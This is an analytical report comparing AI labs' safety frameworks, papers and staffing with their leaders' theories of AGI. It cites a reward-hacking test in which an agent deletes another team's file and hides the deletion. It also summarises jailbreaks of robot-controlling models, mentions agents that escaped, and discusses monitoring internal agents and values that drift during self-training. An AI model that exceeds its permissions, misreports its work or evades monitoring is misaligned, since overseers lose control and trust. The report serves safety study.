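In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of how agents behave when nobody asks them to lie. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, and classes it as a loss-of-control risk. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for several of the 20 models:

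| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. By xAI's definition, the agent did not deceive anyone, because it made no false statement. MASK would not have detected this even if xAI required a dishonesty rate of zero.

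Grok 4.6 got the low dishonesty score and Grok 4.7 got the cheating score, so the figures don't prove that one model is both honest in conversation and dishonest at work. But they are a good reason for SpaceXAI to test for both. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for another Anthropic model that scored 4.1%), but far too narrow to explain the gap between Grok and the best-performing models. Musk's theory can't be the main cause of the cheating either, since a Google model did worse. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

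### How hard a robot may push

Musk's second claim involves a much older kind of safety work. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. In 2016, a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added limits for robots that work beside people, and a 2025 revision of the standard incorporated much of that specification. The limits vary by body part and come from research on how much pressure people can bear before it hurts. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, or up to 280 newtons in a brief knock.

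Engineers can turn the force limit into a speed limit. If F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_R the moving mass of the robot and m_H the mass of the body part, then

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. For an arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, μ is 8 and the maximum permitted speed is 280 / √200,000, or about 0.63 metres per second. Heavier robots have to move more slowly near people, so if the moving mass is 40 kilograms, μ is 20 and the limit falls to about 0.40 metres per second.

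Humanoids are harder to make safe by cutting the power. A factory arm usually stops, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person who pressed the stop button. ISO has therefore been working on a separate standard for robots that have to keep their balance.

Unlike a trained refusal, a force limit works whatever the robot's reason for moving. If the limit is in a controller that the AI model can't change, even a hijacked or misaligned model can't make the robot punch anyone. But the limit doesn't prevent harm the robot can do with very little force, such as by turning on a gas tap or locking a door.

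### Tests of physical common sense

Google DeepMind's robotics researchers work on dangers of that sort, which they call semantic safety. Hassabis doesn't list a body among the ideas still missing for AGI, so the work seems to reflect the group's products more than his theory. In a 2024 project called AutoRT, a language model proposed tasks for robots in Google's offices and directed up to 20 at once. The researchers gave it written rules to avoid tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints became too high, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

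*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called ASIMOV. The researchers used AI to turn hospital injury reports and pictures of real places into questions about what a robot should do. A report of a burnt hand might become a question about passing somebody a hot pan. The score is how often the model's answers agree with people's judgements. The researchers also had a model write rules for robots and amend them when they led to bad answers. With the best of these rules, agreement reached 84.3%.

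That leaves 15.7% of answers wrong. At that rate, a household robot that faced 20 decisions this difficult in a day would get about three wrong. Most real decisions are easier, such as whether it may fold a towel.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in September 2025. The new version adds generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and a model has to notice the danger in time to step in. It also tests whether a model can respect the limits of a particular machine, such as how much weight it can lift. Both versions mainly test judgement, and a model can answer correctly without acting on the answer. A model would also need to know how people get hurt in order to harm someone deliberately.

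### Two makers of humanoids

Bernt Børnich, who runs the robot maker 1X, comes closer than Hassabis to believing in embodiment. He argues that robots will become intelligent by living among people, because a home offers far more variety than a factory line. 1X's home robot, NEO, weighs only about 30 kilograms, and Børnich said at its 2025 launch that it wouldn't handle anything hot, heavy or sharp. This fits the prediction for embodiment, though any company selling robots to families would have to do the same.

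Brett Adcock of Figure AI has called humanoids the ultimate way to deploy AGI. On this view, general AI will be used in robot bodies but need not learn through them. In early 2025 Figure announced a centre for humanoid safety, led by Robert Gruendel. That November Gruendel sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots could hit hard enough to fracture a skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

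### One model in charge of many robots

Different researchers usually study misaligned models and dangerous robots, and few documents cover both. The xAI framework doesn't mention robots. Google DeepMind's plan for AGI safety is about non-physical tasks, although Alex Irpan, who co-wrote it, also worked on ASIMOV. Anthropic's policy mentions robotics only as a field that AI research might speed up.

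In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) used one language model to attack others that controlled robots. The attacking model rewrote a harmful request until the target accepted it, while a checker made sure the robot could carry out the resulting commands. The method often had a 100% success rate, including against a commercial robot dog. The results show that an outsider can hijack the model controlling an individual robot.

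In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its humanoids. An attacker could take complete control of one robot and use it to infect others within range. The attack did not require a misaligned AI model, but one with the hacking skills of the agents that escaped in 2026 might be able to find a similar flaw.

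DeepMind researchers came closest to testing a robot's motives in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on decisions by machines in 824 works of science fiction. Models' answers matched people's judgements 79.4% of the time without written rules and 95.8% with them. Under prompts designed to make the models misbehave, agreement was 23.3% without rules and 92.3% with them. The rules clearly helped, but the models answered questions about stories and did not control robots.

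None of these projects tests what a model with aims of its own could do through a thousand robots at once. Researchers could simulate this by giving a model a fleet of household robots and a hidden goal, then measuring how much harm it did before a monitor noticed. Force limits on each robot might not help much, because the harm could come from many gentle actions, such as locking every door in a building. Human supervision like AutoRT's would also be hard to extend to large fleets. If one person could watch five robots, a company with 10,000 robots would need 2,000 people on duty at all times.

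Musk has thought about this danger, at least in outline. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025, he said he wanted enough votes to keep a strong influence over the "robot army" he was building. Those votes would affect who commands the robots, but not whether the robots obey. He had made a more useful proposal in a 2022 interview with TED, when he suggested giving each robot a chip that nobody could update remotely and that would stop the robot whenever a person told it to. The chip would still work if a hijacked model controlled the whole fleet, as long as someone was close enough for the robot to hear.

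## Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, shares Musk's belief that AI has to learn from the physical world, but he expects the decisive step to come when models improve themselves. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, also expects AI to help build general AI. Their theories are close to those of Amodei and Pachocki, but their companies work under Chinese law and publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. If their leaders' theories drive safety work, Alibaba and DeepSeek should be preparing for runaway acceleration and for misaligned agents inside the lab, as Anthropic is.

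### Wu's three stages

Wu uses "AGI" to mean a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, and he thinks it should free people from 80% of their routine work. In a September 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), he called AGI inevitable and described three stages on the way to superintelligence. In the first, models learn from what people have written. In the second, where Wu placed the technology in 2025, they use tools to carry out tasks people set. In the third, they improve themselves and overtake people.

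Wu thinks the last stage requires raw data from the physical world. A car company planning next year's model relies on surveys, which contain only what drivers remember and choose to mention. He argues that an AI with direct access to all the vehicle's data could design a far better car. Models would also have to build their own training systems, prepare their own data and redesign their own architecture. He expects them to learn continually, with every interaction adjusting their parameters.

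That covers most of the possible routes to general AI, but by September 2026 Wu was stressing recursive self-improvement. Li (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that Wu named it as the specific path to superintelligence, so that is the part of his theory to test.

In the 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with superintelligence. He said he was optimistic because it would multiply what each person can do, and he didn't discuss misuse or loss of control. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. A year later, Wu was equally optimistic when he predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work (Yicai Global, *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, 2026).

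### Thirty-three rounds of self-improvement

By then Alibaba had tried self-improvement on its own model, Qwen3.8-Max. *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (锌产业, 2026) describes the process. The model read test logs and user feedback to find its weaknesses, generated training data to correct them, designed experiments and diagnosed its own errors. It tried the data on a small model first, and data that worked was then used to train the full-sized one. The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 rounds. According to Li, no humans took part.

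Alibaba's announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), reports that the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45. This is weak evidence of acceleration, because other training methods contributed to the gain and Alibaba gave no earlier rate of progress for comparison. The lack of human involvement matters more for safety than the five-point gain.

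Like the imaginary CodeBot, the model could learn from users' complaints to refuse less. If each round of new data removes 2% of the remaining refusals, a model that at first refused 95% of dangerous requests would refuse about 49% after 33 rounds (0.95 × 0.98^33). The first round would lower the figure by less than two percentage points, which a reviewer could mistake for noise. Testing the model on the same dangerous requests after every round would reveal the trend. Alibaba describes checks on the data and on errors but does not mention such a test, though it may have run one.

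The model also spent more than 60 hours on the design of a chip component and reduced its area by 42% with no loss of performance. Alibaba makes its own AI chips, so it could apply self-improvement to hardware as well as software. Hassabis's objection still holds, because somebody has to manufacture the chips. The processor Alibaba announced at the same event won't reach mass production until early 2027.

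Like SpaceXAI, Alibaba presented its model's research abilities as product news. The controls it announced were for customers' agents and included tools for managing how people and agents work together.

### Liang's route through continual learning

The fullest account of Liang's views comes from a leaked meeting with investors. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates selected questions and answers from the meeting, but Liang has not confirmed them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says he was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the record is broadly genuine.

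Liang told the investors that today's agents are limited because they can't learn continually, and that nobody has found a method that works. He wants to solve this problem first because he thinks the solution would speed up DeepSeek's own research, and that general AI would then follow easily. DeepSeek judges a new model first by whether it helps the company build the next one. Liang sees no limit to scaling language models, and expects progress to speed up without passing a critical point. His plan ends with robots, because people need help with physical things such as food and housing. He considers world models irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence, according to ChinaTalk.

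Liang therefore agrees with Amodei about who will do the research and with Sutskever about what is missing. He has reason to worry about sabotage by agents inside DeepSeek and about values that drift as a model learns. Yet ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

Liang was answering investors' questions at a fundraising meeting, where safety concerns would not necessarily come up, but he spoke frankly about other weaknesses. He said that false answers spoil the user's experience but are not a priority, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. Labelled data can improve a model's conduct as well as its skill, so some of that work may help with safety, but Liang described it as a way to catch up with American labs.

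In remarks quoted in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang explained why DeepSeek gives its models away. He called open source a cultural practice more than a business one and said it gives a company soft power. He also argued that keeping models closed would not stop OpenAI's rivals from catching up. DeepSeek earns money by charging business customers to use the models it runs for them.

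### What the companies have signed and published

None of the twelve companies whose safety policies METR listed in December 2025 is Chinese. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, had promised to write one. In May 2024 it signed the commitments that governments collected at the Seoul AI summit, which asked companies to publish a safety framework by February 2025.

| Company | Commitments signed | Safety work published or joined |
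|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Qwen3Guard, a family of models that label requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe |
| DeepSeek | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | Safety tests of its R1 model, published with the *Nature* paper of September 2025 |
| Zhipu | The same, and the Seoul commitments | A risk framework for open-weight models, written with Concordia AI |

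The industry commitments are broad. Under a newer version, companies are to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but that wording doesn't specify how capable a model must be before a company has to act. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in *Nature* that people could retrain a public model to weaken its protections, but they continued with open release.

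Zhipu has gone furthest, helping to write a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three contributors from Zhipu and five from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Helping to write the framework doesn't commit Zhipu to following it, but the company also released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, as Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), noted in September. Staging can give a developer time to find problems before it publishes the weights, which it can't recall.

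Those three names are also the best public clue to who works on severe risks at these companies. Job advertisements for such roles revealed a good deal about OpenAI, but they have not done the same for the Chinese labs.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Research institutes have done much more of this work than the companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI published a framework that they hoped developers would adopt. A model in the green zone needs only ordinary care. If a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill to check for it.

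The laboratory then tested leading models itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, its July 2025 report, found that none had crossed a red line. Most had reached the yellow line for persuasion, but none had reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February with tests that also covered deception and self-replication. The same month, institutes in Beijing published another set of frontier risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

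These are close to the dangers that Wu's and Liang's theories imply. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has publicly adopted the Shanghai framework, and Zhipu's work with Concordia is the closest any of the three has come to using it. An outside institute can test a finished model, especially if its weights are public, but it can't see what the model does inside the company during a month of automated training.

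### Whether a slowdown would serve American interests

Some Chinese commentators think American warnings about self-improvement would hold China back. The best argued case is *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a reply to Pachocki's essay by the commentary account 底线思维. Its argument, which doesn't depend on Pachocki being insincere, is that a general slowdown would be an asymmetric brake because it would stop everyone else from catching up with the leader. International coordination would determine who may enter the market, outside audits would determine who gets certified, and compulsory standards would favour whoever wrote them. China has already seen this happen with semiconductors, where security rules cut it off from advanced equipment.

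Some proposals for slowing AI development could help Chinese labs catch up. Suppose an American lab is nine months ahead of a Chinese one. If both stop for three months, the gap stays the same. But if a rule applies only above a level of ability that the Chinese lab hasn't reached, only the American lab waits, and its lead falls to six months. Amodei proposes an American law requiring a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and OpenAI's proposed limits would apply to the most capable models first. Both would probably help labs that are behind, at least until they reached the same level.

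底线思维 also points out that Pachocki wants to solve alignment with automated researchers whose reasoning people may be unable to check, and that slowing AI down could slow safety research too. Both are real difficulties for OpenAI. The reply proposes treating safety as a capability that China should develop openly and better than anyone else. It recalls an old Chinese story in which a king fears that a puppet is alive, and its maker takes it apart to show him the leather, wood and glue.

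Publishing weights lets outsiders test a model without permission, which OpenAI's customers can't do with its hidden reasoning. But the weights are billions of numbers, which are much harder to interpret than the materials of a physical product. The proposed remedy also doesn't specify when a lab should stop if its safety work falls behind. The argument comes from a commentator rather than a company, and Liang's stated reasons for openness are culture and influence.

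### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Chinese rules explain some of what the companies do. Since August 2023, firms that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output lawful, which includes upholding "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test a model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Any company subject to these rules needs a tool like Qwen3Guard. The rules cover training data and what the public sees, but not what an agent may do inside a lab.

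They don't explain the silence about loss of control, because a Chinese company that discussed this risk would be following its government's lead. China's AI regulator flagged the danger in September 2026, along with the risks of combining AI and biology, as AI Safety in China reported. The third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework has separate guidance for managing agents, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

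The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also counts against a purely national explanation, since it gave failing grades to DeepSeek, to xAI in the United States and to Mistral in France. The index rewards transparency, though, so a low grade may partly reflect how little a company discloses.

Open release explains a different omission, since protecting weights from theft makes little sense when the lab is about to give them away. It also makes drift harder to monitor. By September 2025, developers had made more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's models. Testing each of them monthly would take about two million tests a year, and Wu wants future models to update themselves on people's own devices, where Alibaba might not see them at all. A company can still supervise its own agents and publish thresholds. Meta published its first framework while it was still releasing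 weights.

Liang accepts that America will stay ahead for now. But distance from the frontier is a weaker excuse for not assessing the risk of loss of control than it was in 2025, when no model in the Shanghai tests came near the yellow line for uncontrolled research. In the summer of 2026, Concordia's monitoring platform reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Meta assessed Muse Spark's risk of loss of control even though that model was also well behind the best models at machine-learning engineering.

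Zhipu is the most useful comparison with DeepSeek because it works under the same rules, also publishes weights and also trails the American leaders. Yet Zhipu has helped write a framework, so those three conditions can't explain the difference between the two companies, though the difference is so far mostly on paper. Outsiders can't rule out secrecy as the explanation, since DeepSeek, like SSI, could have a careful system for watching its agents without disclosing it.

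The leaders' theories don't explain the gap with Anthropic in safety priorities either, since they and Amodei expect nearly the same outcome. They feel differently about it. Wu said in 2025 that once AI can improve itself, humanity will have pressed the accelerator, and he welcomed the prospect. Amodei expects the same acceleration but wants to slow it down.

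## Frameworks, hiring and research compared across the labs

Amodei and Liang expect much the same future, but only Amodei's company has published a safety framework for it. Among the labs that have published frameworks, the leaders disagree about the route to general AI, yet the frameworks cover nearly the same dangers.

### Five frameworks side by side

The table compares the newest frameworks from five labs. "Threshold" means the lab defines a level of ability or risk at which it must act. "Mention" means the lab names the danger without defining such a level. "Legal only" means the danger appears only in a second document, which the lab wrote to comply with new laws.

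| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Mention |
| Cyberattacks | Legal only | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Mention |
| Manipulation | Legal only | Mention | Threshold | Nothing | Mention |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, within loss of control | Nothing |
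| Misalignment | Threshold | Mention | Threshold | Threshold | Mention |
| Learning after release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Robots | Mention | Nothing | Nothing | Mention | Nothing |

Most entries draw on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which summarises each framework as it stood on 3 June. SpaceXAI's column uses the framework that took effect on 30 June. OpenAI's column uses the April 2025 framework, which the company has been rewriting since August. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, AMI Labs, SSI and Ineffable have no columns because none appears to have published its own framework.

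The two mentions of robots are brief. Anthropic names robotics as a field that AI might speed up, and Meta lists "physical autonomy" among the dangers it is still learning to evaluate.

The legal documents help to explain why Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic reserves that policy for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human survival, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, from March 2026, also covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Cyberattacks have therefore moved to a lower tier of severity, but the compliance framework still sets two levels for them. A model reaches the first if it gives an attacker meaningful help and the second if it can run a whole operation alone. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, similarly covers manipulation and loss of control, which are not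 tracked categories in the company's main framework.

### How far the frameworks agree

All five labs cover weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment in some form. Four cover manipulation and four cover automated AI research. Apart from manipulation, these dangers are the main concerns under the theory of scaling, and labs prepare for them even when their leaders stress something else. Hassabis, for example, thinks a big idea may be missing, and Musk emphasises truth-seeking and the physical world.

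The agreement extends beyond these labs. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks and six cover automated AI research. None lists robots or learning after release as a danger. Amazon has a very large fleet of warehouse robots, but its policy addresses weapons, cyberattacks and automated research instead.

The frameworks have also become more alike. In METR's December list, Google DeepMind was the only one of the five labs in the table that covered manipulation. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI covered it too, mainly in documents that follow new laws or codes. None of their leaders had adopted a theory that made manipulation more important.

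The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In its first framework, Google said it "would" put development on hold if its safeguards weren't ready. In the second, it said only that its response "may" include a pause, and the third contained no such commitment. Leaders who expect runaway acceleration have more reason than others to keep such a pledge, but Anthropic and OpenAI weakened theirs too.

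Some gaps in the table are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a faulty update makes household robots drop heavy objects, and 60 people die in 60 homes. If each death counts as a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is much higher. A company could work hard on robot accidents and still leave them out of a document about harm on this scale.

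Learning after release is missing from the frameworks for a different reason. They mostly list the kinds of harm a model could cause, and learning after release is a way for a model to become dangerous. It is fairer to compare when each lab has to examine a released model again. Anthropic has the most definite timetable, since it must report on all its public models every three to six months. Google and OpenAI mostly wait for a new version or a jump in ability, and Meta says only that it may re-evaluate its safeguards periodically. The leaders' theories would predict the reverse, since continual learning matters more to Hassabis than to Amodei.

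### What the grades can and can't show

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale that tops out at 4.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Alibaba 0.87, xAI 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47. Anthropic and DeepSeek have similar theories but scored far apart, so a shared theory doesn't guarantee the same standard of safety work.

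The overall grades don't show which dangers a lab puts first, because they also cover privacy, whistleblowing and military use, among other things. One indicator relates more closely to the predictions because it covers whether a company has a plan to monitor and control the AI systems its own staff use. A leader who expects automated research should see the most danger in those systems.

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published something on this, though Google DeepMind's promise applied only under certain conditions and Meta mainly promised to assess the risk and report it. The institute found no public plan from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. However, Zhipu told the institute that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days and analyses every interaction for abnormal activity. The other three labs may also monitor their models without telling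 the public.

A public plan can also leave gaps. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished safety-testing its model only after staff were already using it widely. That order makes more sense for a company worried mainly about customers than for one that expects agents inside the lab to become dangerous first.

### Who works on safety

The same index includes a survey that asked companies to list their technical safety teams, describe what each team does and estimate how many researchers and engineers it has. Of the five companies that responded, only Zhipu gave a headcount, reporting ten or more people in a centre that works on the safety of current products. The survey therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic has more safety staff than OpenAI, or how many people at either company study a particular danger.

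OpenAI named eight teams and projects. One interprets chains of thought, another studies scheming and whether models' written reasoning is faithful, and a third works on automating alignment research. All three closely fit Pachocki's theory. The rest cover preparedness, interpretability, oversight and control, and tests for dangerous abilities and for alignment.

Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Meta listed one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and another for security. None of these teams is named after robots or learning after release, though an alignment team could study drift. The lists also don't show how large each team is.

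Counting vacancies by subject would introduce a different error, because vacancies measure planned growth rather than current staff. A lab with 50 interpretability researchers and one opening would seem less interested in interpretability than a lab with no interpretability researchers and two openings. The most useful count would include both staff and vacancies, with each person or vacancy listed under one main subject.

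Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supply mentors to MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute lists the same subjects for all three: AI control, methods for supervising very capable models, deliberately misaligned test models, the inner workings of models, model welfare and security. Anthropic and OpenAI also run part of the programme together. Labs that hire from MATS will get people with similar interests, whatever their leaders believe about the path to general AI.

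The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the company has since published work on biosecurity.

Departures get more news coverage than hiring, but they are weak evidence of a lab's priorities. If 15% of a lab's staff leave each year, a safety team of 60 will lose about nine people even if the lab's priorities stay the same. Some people who leave continue the same work elsewhere. Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI, for example, is weak evidence about Anthropic's interest in catastrophic risk. Jimmy Ba's departure from xAI is also hard to interpret, because half of the founding team had left by then. Departures would be stronger evidence if safety staff left at a higher rate than other researchers at the same lab and the lab did not replace them.

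### Counting safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted the papers into nine approaches, such as interpretability and safety evaluations. They found few or no papers on deliberately misaligned test models, on safety among several interacting AI systems, or on making systems safe by design, and doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to study these subjects.

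The first of those gaps has since narrowed, at least in researcher training, because all three labs now mentor people in that area. LeCun favours safety by design, so its near-absence from labs built on language models fits the idea that leaders' theories shape research. But three labs with similar theories are too few to test that idea properly.

The count is rough. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, gives a total of 61 papers on its page of the same title, while another version gives 80. In a comment under Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. An omission that large could change which approach a lab appears to favour.

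The study also covers only technical work done before deployment, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out. That later study examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, and found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before deployment. A model that keeps learning would need more research on what happens after deployment.

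For a newer count, the Future of Life Institute took Zach Stein-Perlman's list of papers, which ran to July 2025, extended it to the end of May 2026 and added more companies. The list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and leaves out model cards and capabilities research.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
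| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three labs produced 114 of the 127 papers, or about 90%. Meta published six in the three years to the end of 2025 and three in the next five months. LeCun was at the company for nearly all of the first period. The higher rate would be consistent with Meta worrying more about language models, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. DeepSeek had none in the count, though it did publish safety tests of its R1 model as part of a broader paper.

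Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of each lab's research that concerns safety. Finke gave a language model the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and asked how likely each was to be about safety. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

Anthropic's falling share is compatible with its growing number of papers. A lab that publishes 8 safety papers out of 10 one year and 20 out of 40 a few years later has more than doubled its safety output, though the share has dropped from 80% to 50%. The figures are also a poor guide to how researchers divide their time. Commenters pointed out that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of other science, which lowers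 its share, and most labs keep their best methods for improving language models secret, which raises theirs.

Neither of the newer counts sorts papers by subject, as testing the predictions would require. OpenAI's survey answers offer a small sample. As examples of its recent alignment research, the company listed work on interpreting reward models, training agents to report their own misbehaviour, discovering unknown misalignment in real use, and testing how well people can monitor reasoning. The work on monitoring reasoning follows from Pachocki's theory. Discovering unknown misalignment would help catch a model whose values had drifted, although OpenAI's leaders put little emphasis on continual learning.

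### Scoring the predictions

In the next table, "met" means that a lab did what its leader's theory predicted, whatever its reason.

| Lab | Prediction | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prepares for runaway research and misaligned agents | Met | It has a threshold for each |
| Anthropic | Protects its weights strongly against theft | Undecidable | It has set no date for its strongest protection, and outsiders can't inspect its security |
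| OpenAI | Prepares for runaway research and misaligned agents | Met | It tracks self-improvement and monitored internal coding agents before the July break-in, though not every training run |
| OpenAI | Keeps models' reasoning readable | Met | It tries not to train the reasoning and has staff who study it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Put robots and learning after release last | Met | Neither company has a threshold for them |
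| Google DeepMind | Prepares for runaway research and misaligned agents | Met | It has levels for both |
| Google DeepMind | Prepares for values that drift | Failed | Its safety plan postpones the problem |
| Meta under LeCun | Puts objectives and prediction errors first | Undecidable | LeCun seems to have had little say in safety policy |
| AMI Labs | Puts objectives and prediction errors first | Undecidable | Its public language fits, but it has little work to judge |
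| SSI | Tests systems repeatedly as they learn | Undecidable | It keeps its research secret |
| Ineffable | Tests systems repeatedly as they learn | Undecidable | It has no released system to retest |
| xAI in 2025 | Puts honesty first | Met | A model had to pass an honesty test before release |
| SpaceXAI since June 2026 | Puts honesty first | Failed | The new framework has no such condition |
| Tesla | Puts physical injury first | Undecidable | Musk's proposals are not evidence of Tesla's practice |
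| 1X | Puts physical injury first | Met | Its home robot is light and avoids hot, heavy or sharp objects |
| Alibaba | Prepares for runaway research and misaligned agents | Failed | It has announced self-improvement without a plan for monitoring it |
| DeepSeek | Prepares for misaligned agents and values that drift | Failed | It has published no plan for either |

Seven predictions came true, four failed and six are undecidable. This seems to support the theories moderately, but a prediction is stronger evidence if it would have failed at other labs. Since April 2026, the prediction about runaway research and misaligned agents would have come true at Meta too. Every lab in the first table gives little or no space to robots or to learning after release. The prediction about 1X would probably come true at any maker of home robots.

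Only two of the seven clearly set a lab apart. OpenAI has built an unusually large part of its safety work around readable reasoning, and xAI is the only one of the labs compared that made an honesty score a condition of release. Anthropic is a weaker third case, because it bases the deadline for its interpretability research on Amodei's forecast.

Google DeepMind's failure is the most informative of the four. The lab has published 40 safety papers since 2023, and Hassabis ran it while its researchers wrote both the safety plan and the current framework. A lack of staff or influence therefore can't easily explain why it put off work on drift. The scores for Alibaba and DeepSeek depend more on what the companies disclose. But their silence about monitoring is more informative than SSI's, because both publish models and describe how they build them, while SSI keeps nearly everything secret.

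The undecidable cases include every prediction about world models and both predictions about the start-ups that want AI to learn from experience, so most of the evidence comes from labs that build language models. It shows that leaders with fairly similar theories make similar preparations, but not what a well-funded lab with a very different theory would do once it had a product.

### Whether research and hiring show more than policy

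OpenAI's research and staffing reflect its leader's theory more clearly than its formal policy does. The Preparedness Framework puts most dangers from misaligned agents in a category for further study, but at least three of the eight teams and projects OpenAI named follow from its interest in reasoning and automated research. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models during training. It corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. OpenAI had more reason to look for this mistake than a lab that placed little value on readable reasoning would have had.

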